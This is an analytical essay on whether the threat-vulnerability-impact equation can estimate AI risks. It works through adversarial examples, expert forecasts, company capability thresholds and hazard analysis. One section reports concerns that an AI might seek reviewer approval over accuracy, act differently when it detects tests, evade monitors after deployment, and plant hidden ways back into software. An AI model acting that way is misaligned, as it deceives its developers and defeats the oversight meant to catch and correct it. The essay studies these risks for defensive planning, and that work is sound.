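AI makes correlation more important because a single model can raise all three terms. Take the company that faces 0.1 attempts a year on its payment system, each with a 0.2 chance of success and a loss of $50 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is powerful enough to raise every term fivefold, and otherwise it changes nothing. In the bad case there are 0.5 attempts a year, all succeed, and each costs $250 million, for an expected loss of $125 million. The overall expected loss is

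0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $125 million = $13.4 million

An analyst who averages each term first will get 0.14 attempts, a 0.28 chance of success and a loss of $70 million. The product is about $2.7 million, a fifth of the correct figure. Multiplying the terms separately for each possible level of AI capability, then averaging the products, avoids this error.

Cox also objects that the risks calculated for separate targets may not sum to the total risk. Suppose two power lines supply a town and either can carry the full load. Losing one line costs nothing, so each line on its own has a risk of zero. But if there is a 1% chance a year that attackers destroy both, and a blackout costs $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

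Timing can also link the terms, as when attackers wait for days when a company has not yet installed a patch. Frequency alone can also mislead. In *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, Cox (2009) argues that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is not always preferable. Suppose a company will replace a machine after five years. One fault always occurs in the machine's tenth year, a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another occurs at random with a frequency of 0.05 a year. The first will never affect the company, while the second has about a 22% chance of occurring before the machine is replaced.

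### Attackers who change their plans

An analyst can estimate correlations and build them into the terms, but an attacker who changes plans after seeing a new defence is harder to account for. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm after that response.

Suppose the company's customer database is also worth attacking. An attempt on it has a 0.3 chance of success, and a successful one would cost the company $30 million. There are still 0.1 attempts a year in total, and the attacker chooses whichever target has the higher expected damage. The company can afford either to protect the payment system heavily or to protect both targets moderately.

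| Defence | Expected yearly loss if attackers choose payments | Expected yearly loss if attackers choose the database | Loss after the attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 million | $0.9 million | $1 million |
| Heavy protection for payments | $0.25 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Moderate protection for both | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

Heavy protection for the payment system saves $100,000 a year, because the attackers move to the database. An analyst who assumes that they will keep choosing the payment system would estimate the saving at $750,000. Moderate protection for both saves $400,000. The calculation assumes that attackers want to do as much damage as possible. A thief who can't sell the data might stay with the payment system, and the answer would change.

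Military analysts add a third level, the operator's response after the attack. The National Research Council recommended this approach for power grids, railways and other networks. It noted that students at the Naval Postgraduate School had used such network models in more than 100 studies.

Multiplying the terms can overstate the benefit of safeguards on an AI model, because criminals who are blocked may switch to another model. If a developer blocks 90% of the criminals who use its model, but 70% of those it blocks get equivalent help from a model they can download, the number of criminals with AI help falls by only 27%. An estimate that ignored switching would put the reduction at 90%, more than three times the actual figure.

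### What the attacker knows

One dispute about the equation was over how information affects its probabilities. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended expected consequences as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that the difference is fundamental because attackers can do research too, including on the defender's estimates.

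An estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the one in the middle. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might copy the attack ranked most likely, which would make even a random ranking come true.

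Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with a second example. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from whichever plan is used to 200,000. Plan B seems the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender would concentrate on B.

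But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending only against B would save 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence would save 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

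The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. The expected deaths in each case follow from Brown and Cox's numbers:

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing decisive | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which column applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, or choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In this example, that means defending both lightly, which results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000.

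They also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because the attacker gives up if neither will work. Their own numbers don't support this. The probability of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. Without any defence, expected deaths would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker learned nothing, so the risk is higher even though the threat is lower.

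Every figure in the table still comes from multiplying probabilities by deaths. The error is to fix the probability of each attack before asking what the attacker could learn. AI is likely to make this error more harmful. An AI agent that cheaply examines thousands of systems gives its user the kind of knowledge shown in the right-hand columns, where a defence concentrated on one target does worst. The attackers in the PHP campaign had already chosen which firewalls to target this way.

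Past success rates can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers alike succeed roughly twice as often with type B as with type A. Type B looks harder overall, in the bottom row, only because the elite attackers rarely try it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

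Comparisons of attacks with and without AI could go wrong in the same way. If unskilled criminals use AI more than skilled ones do, AI-assisted attacks may fail more often than unassisted ones even though AI improves every attacker's chances. To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst has to compare attackers of similar skill.

### How much of the equation survives

Ezell objected that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his article had already identified, that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

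A counterexample disproves the claim that the equation always ranks risks correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had made only the weaker claim that it is a useful first-order indicator, which can be true even if it sometimes fails. The counterexamples don't show how often it fails in practice. An analyst can also allow for an attacker's private knowledge without having it, by averaging over what the attacker might discover, as Brown and Cox do in their own example. This works only if the analyst knows what kinds of research the attacker could do.

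Brown and Cox observed that nobody had shown the equation gave better results than chance. Ezell had pointed to a US military system for forecasting political crises, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox replied that an evaluation of the system had come close to those figures with a naive model based largely on what had happened before. Such a model can score well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every new conflict.

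Robust optimisation has difficulties too. Somebody must decide which possibilities to include, and a defender who prepares for a very unlikely worst case may spend money that would save more lives elsewhere. In the first column of Brown and Cox's example, 60,000 more people die under the cautious defence than under the concentrated one.

The National Research Council accepted the three terms as a framework but rejected their product as a way to calculate terrorism risk. It distinguished correlation between the terms from feedback, which critics often conflate. Analysts can, in principle, account for correlation by estimating each term conditionally on the others. Feedback is harder to represent, because a decision that changes one term leads people to change the others.

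The council was much more positive about DHS's models of natural hazards. It found that none of DHS's other methods was yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. It also advised DHS not to combine terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk.

Even so, the council saw a case where the equation was useful. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used a DHS tool built on the three terms to study a possible bomb attack on one of its properties. A computer simulation showed that the damage could be worse than its engineers had expected. The team then compared several combinations of reinforcement and security, and managers chose one that suited their budget and tolerance for risk. They didn't need an accurate yearly probability of attack, because they were comparing ways to protect the same property.

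### When a vulnerability becomes a threat

The three terms are hardest to separate when the possible attacker is an AI system. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the division is clear in most security problems. A terrorist group is the threat, and a gap in the perimeter is the vulnerability. But if an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers, the vulnerabilities in its training and oversight have produced the threat. This concern belongs mainly to the "autonomous power" view of AI, and the Federation does not estimate how likely it is.

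The Federation describes three such weaknesses. Developers train AI systems on measurable goals, such as answers that reviewers rate highly, and a system may learn to seek approval at the expense of accuracy. Reviewers may not notice this, especially if the system can recognise a test and has learned which behaviour leads to correction. Finally, companies give useful systems access to data, tools and accounts. A harmful system would resemble a disloyal employee who already has a password and knows how the organisation works. It might also create new vulnerabilities, for example by hiding ways to get back into important software.

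One fact can affect two terms. Suppose a company's AI agents face 100 conflicts a year, in each of which they could cause $1 million of damage, and that without correction they would act harmfully in 20 of them. Reviewers miss half of the bad behaviour during training, so the finished agents attempt harm in ten. Monitors also miss half of the attempts after deployment, so five succeed and the expected loss is $5 million a year.

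If better oversight cuts the share missed from a half to a quarter at both stages, there will be five attempts a year, 1.25 of them will succeed, and the loss will fall to $1.25 million. An analyst who counted oversight only as part of vulnerability would expect ten attempts and a loss of $2.5 million, and so would undervalue the improvement.

The improvement could also be much smaller. The bad behaviour that survives better training may be the hardest for monitors to detect. If they miss 80% of it, four of the five attempts will succeed and the loss will be $4 million. The number of attempts has halved, but vulnerability has risen because the training removed only the obvious cases. To choose between these estimates, the company needs to test its monitors on behaviour that got past its reviewers, because tests on easy cases will make the monitors look better than they are.

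### Scenarios and warning lines

Another approach keeps the idea that several conditions must coincide, but does not multiply them. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, divide a risk into deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to 18 language models.

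The scheme treats capability as separate from the threat, unlike the American definitions. This suits AI developers, who can test what a model can do long before they know who will misuse it. The environment covers some of the equation's vulnerability term. The scheme has no separate term for impact because the severity of the outcome helps determine the limits.

Analysts combine threat, vulnerability and impact into scenarios and set two limits for each area of risk. A red line marks an outcome they consider intolerable, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and developers can release it as usual while they keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they must strengthen the safeguards and control its release, and in the red zone they must suspend development or release.

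In tests that ended in July 2025, no model crossed a red line, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of current risk. The biological and chemical tests also show a limit of the method, because a test of capability covers only one of the three parts. In those tests, Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

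Unlike an expected loss, the lines avoid false precision and indicate what a developer should do next. But they have no common unit, so they can't be used to compare the severity of a yellow result in cyber attacks with one in persuasion, or to estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent. A model just below a line also gets the same treatment as one far below it. One area, collusion among several AI agents to commit fraud, received no zone because that risk can't be judged from a single model's capabilities.

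## Capabilities with no record

To multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, an analyst needs a list of scenarios and some basis for the numbers in each one. A bank's fraud department has both, because decades of records show which frauds occur and what they cost. A novel AI capability has no record of past use, so analysts have no past rates to start from and can't be sure they have thought of all its uses.

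A missing number is easier to deal with than a missing scenario. An analyst who doesn't know whether an attack will happen once in ten years or once in a thousand can calculate the risk for both. But a scenario that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible. Suppose a company's listed risks come to $4 million a year, and an unlisted one has a 1% chance each year of costing $1 billion. The true total is $14 million, but checking the listed numbers won't reveal the other $10 million.

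### What a clean record shows

An AI agent that has completed 1,000 test tasks without doing harm may still do harm in the next one. If it does harm with probability p in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out ten million tasks a year could still see 30,000 harmful ones. Lowering the company's bound to one harmful task a year would take 30 million clean tasks.

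For events that happen over time, the bound is three divided by the number of years without an event. If nobody has broken into the company's payment system for 15 years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 break-ins a year, or one every five years.

Both versions assume that the future will resemble the period on record. If criminals gained access to a much more capable AI model six months ago, only those six months describe the new conditions, and the bound rises from 0.2 to 6 break-ins a year (3/0.5). Six a year may be very unlikely, but the record can't rule it out. If a better model arrives every six months, the relevant record never gets longer than six months.

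The company could pool its record with those of 1,000 similar companies. Six months without a break-in at any of them gives 500 company-years and an upper bound of 0.006 break-ins per company per year. This works only if break-ins at different companies are independent. If a single new method would work against all of them and nobody has tried it yet, a thousand clean records provide little more evidence than one.

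Test results have the same weakness. If 1,000 test tasks are variations on 20 situations, and the agent always behaves the same way in each situation, the bound is closer to 3/20 (15%) than to 3/1,000 (0.3%).

### A complete catalogue with a gap

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that computer attackers use. Guru and colleagues used it to classify the activity of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They recorded 13,873 actions, and every one fitted an existing entry.

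The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had the highest risk score. It stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of an attack, decide what to do next and act without waiting for a person, but the catalogue had no entry for this. The group's individual techniques were ordinary, and several low-risk users had used more of them. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7% of the variation in the score.

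The score includes points for automation, which partly explains why this group ranked first. But the group had also broken into real targets, so the scoring method isn't the only reason for its rank.

Anthropic has discussed with MITRE how to extend the ATT&CK catalogue, and is developing ways to detect attacks that an agent runs by itself. Because ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, new entries will help defenders recognise the next such campaign but could not have helped with the first.

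### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Where there is no record, analysts often ask experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

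In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. The researchers then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the study's 13 hypothetical capabilities, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

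The error in timing matters because the two risk estimates, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, differ by a factor of five. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, they imply 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year. Someone who used the lower estimate because the capability seemed years away would have chosen the wrong one by the experts' own reasoning. The test of o3 did not show whether the 1.5% estimate was right.

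A second group of forecasts erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The figures are the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three central tasks.

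| Forecasters | With the internet only | With AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

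AI did well on a difficult test sooner than experts expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected. Making every forecast more pessimistic would have corrected the error about the test but worsened the one about novices.

### Harm without an attacker or a target

Some possible harms don't fit the equation because nobody attempts them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that interactions among AI models, other software and people may produce results that nobody programmed. Researchers call this emergence. Because advanced systems are also opaque, institutions may be unable to foresee failures and may have to respond after they happen.

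The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten AI agents form 45 pairs, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A company that tests each of its 100 agents separately has tested none of these combinations. Most may be harmless, but the company doesn't know which ones to examine.

Once an analyst has identified a harmful interaction, such as trading programs reacting to each other and causing a market crash, the equation can represent how often it happens and how much harm it does. Gradual changes are harder to represent. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 article for *Lawfare* that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse look mainly at the last step before the harm. They proposed that people also examine structure, meaning how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions. For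 example, if AI helps one state locate a rival's nuclear forces, the rival may feel pressure to use them early, even though every system works as intended.

Suppose two rival states each allow 30 minutes to check a warning of an attack. Every year, each state cuts this time by 10% because it fears the other will act faster. The first cut removes only three minutes, but after ten years about ten and a half minutes remain. An analyst can include the shorter check in the vulnerability term, as a higher chance that a false alarm leads to war. But there is no attacker whose plans the analyst could study, and an analyst who assesses each year's cut separately might never find one large enough to reject.

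### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies deal with novel capabilities mainly by setting capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. A company can apply a threshold by testing what a model can do, without estimating how many people will attempt an attack. In a 2025 comparison that Anterola and colleagues cite, METR found such thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies. Eight of the 12 also stated conditions for halting development.

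OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Net new means roughly that people could not already cause the harm without advanced AI, which is close to requiring that AI raise a term of the equation from zero. Read strictly, this criterion excludes familiar crimes that AI only makes more common, which make up most of the $67.9 billion in added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated. The requirement that a risk be measurable could also exclude capabilities that nobody yet knows how to test. A slow structural change would qualify only if it were irremediable.

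In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared how the three leading companies worded their cyber thresholds, using frameworks dated between April 2025 and February 2026.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
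| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with serious attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm the model adds |
| Anthropic | None | – |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

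The Critical threshold had its first real use in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level, but it gave no probability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems largely by itself.

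This shows the main advantage of a threshold. OpenAI could warn the public within days of seeing the first results, without knowing who would misuse Astra or how often, both of which it would have needed to estimate expected harm.

The comparison also shows why outsiders find thresholds hard to use. The same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold and later dropped the category, although it still tests for cyber capabilities. Companies often rely on private tests, so nobody else can check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that the company with the loosest rules will put pressure on the others to match it.

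A company can also change its own threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level, and after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's new monitoring needed about 20% more computing. A company may rewrite its rules at such a moment because it has learned something or because it finds the old rules inconvenient, and outsiders need to compare the two versions to tell which.

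Thresholds don't solve the problem of missing scenarios either, because someone must think of a dangerous capability before anyone can test for it. A model that fails a test may still succeed when users give it better tools or more time.

### Watching the rate of progress

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, has no typical attack or victim. It could worsen many other risks, including misuse, loss of human control and the concentration of power. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a trigger based on the rate of progress. Analysts choose a measure of AI capability, work out its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. The researchers say this trigger already covers the wording of all three companies' thresholds for automated research.

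This approach doesn't require a list of scenarios. If AI research suddenly accelerates, the trigger can detect the acceleration before anyone knows what it will lead to. The approach also uses results that developers can collect with every new model, whereas they might wait decades for enough catastrophes to estimate a rate.

But the trigger has to allow for ordinary variation, which delays detection. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 12 points a year, and analysts treat a model as a break in the trend only if it scores at least six points above the expected level. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the index moves one point further above the expected level each month and takes six months to reach the trigger. By then it has risen by 12 points, a full year's progress at the old rate. The delay is longer if the analysts keep updating the trend to include the new results.

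Steady progress would never set off a trigger based on the rate of progress, even if it eventually produced extremely dangerous models, so the trigger has to be combined with some limit on the level of capability. Developers also have to apply the trigger to unreleased models, because automated research would begin inside a company and might speed up there long before the public saw a new model.

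### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Safety engineers have another way to look for failures that have never happened. They start with the losses they want to prevent and examine how the whole system could allow them. One widely used version is system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Engineers using it diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. They then ask how each control action could become unsafe.

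Take the company's AI agent that pays invoices. The payment action can go wrong if the agent

- fails to pay a bill that is due
- pays a forged invoice
- pays before the fraud check has finished
- keeps making payments after a manager withdraws approval.

For each case, the engineers look for causes, including ones in which every part works as designed. The agent might wait three seconds for a fraud check that sometimes takes four. Testing the agent and the fraud software separately would find nothing wrong. The company can fix this by making the agent wait for an answer, and it doesn't need to estimate how often the delay would have led to a fraud.

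The method suits accidents and interactions because it doesn't need an attacker or a past rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives system safety assessment its own section, separate from evaluations. But an analysis can list hundreds of possible failures, with no way to tell which matter most. It also depends on how well the engineers understand the system. They can draw the diagram for one company's payments, but nobody has a complete one for a language model that millions of people connect to their own software, and no single organisation could change all the parts.

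### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of CSET, proposes separating what the evidence supports from what it doesn't exclude. The title refers to the habit of asking experts for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn argues that a single number mixes randomness with ignorance. Probabilities often work well for computer intrusions, which are common enough for statistics, but most of the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

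Lohn uses a die to explain the difference. You have seen three of its six sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. You know that one side out of six has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

These answers come from three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for an outcome (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

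Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to a study in which one group of experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a more sceptical group put it at 0.001. The two groups could agree on how much evidence there is for a catastrophe (Belief = 0.0005) and still give these answers if they disagreed about the evidence against one. The sceptics might have strong evidence against a catastrophe (N = 0.4995), while the worried group had hardly any (N = 0.0015) and considered itself almost wholly ignorant.

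Lohn recommends also asking every expert how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur, and how strong it is that the risk won't. The answers can change a combined estimate a great deal. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur. The combined estimate depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining their views.

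| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the first row, both experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so their evidence accumulates. In the other rows, the experts' beliefs partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule removes the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

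Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, that no rule is always best, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. The formula for probability can also greatly overstate an expert's confidence. For the expert in the first row who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and has no evidence against one, it gives a probability of 0.15/(0.15 + 0), or 100%.

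The method can also give a range of expected losses too wide to show how much to spend. If Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997, treating them as the lowest and highest possible probabilities gives an expected loss between $1 million and $997 million for a $1 billion disaster. A $50 million safeguard is worth buying at the high end of that range but not at the low end. The range is wide because there is little evidence either way, so the manager still needs a rule for choosing, such as preparing for the worst case.

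### The case for keeping a rough estimate

Supporters of the equation reply that avoiding a number doesn't avoid the judgement behind it. Suppose a company adopts safeguards costing $20 million a year when its model reaches a certain test score. The safeguards would prevent half of all successful attacks, each of which costs $2 billion. They pay for themselves only if there would otherwise be more than 0.02 successful attacks a year:

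0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $20 million

The company that sets its threshold at that score has in effect judged that attacks become at least this frequent there, unless it has another reason for the safeguards. A rival that waits for a higher score has made a different judgement. If neither company writes its figure down, nobody can compare the two figures or ask for the evidence behind them. Google DeepMind's threshold even refers to added expected harm, which nobody can assess without some view of how likely and how damaging attacks are.

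Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to show what a threshold implies and where it should be, but not to decide whether a company may release a model. The biological estimate they left blank is still useful because it shows which studies are needed.

People can also revise an explicit estimate when evidence arrives. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters what had happened in the Active Site trial, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from copying.

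The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the opposing view that a probability should carry no weight without evidence. A forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years shouldn't persuade anyone, however precise it is. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A policymaker who hears only the median of 0.3% wouldn't know how much the estimates differed.

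Experience also cannot correct every part of an estimate. By the 3/n rule, it would take 1,000 years without a large outbreak to rule out a risk above 0.3% a year, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Researchers can correct the estimates that go into the calculation much sooner. After seeing the trial, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the central tasks if it were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A new trial could check the 2026 figure in eight weeks.
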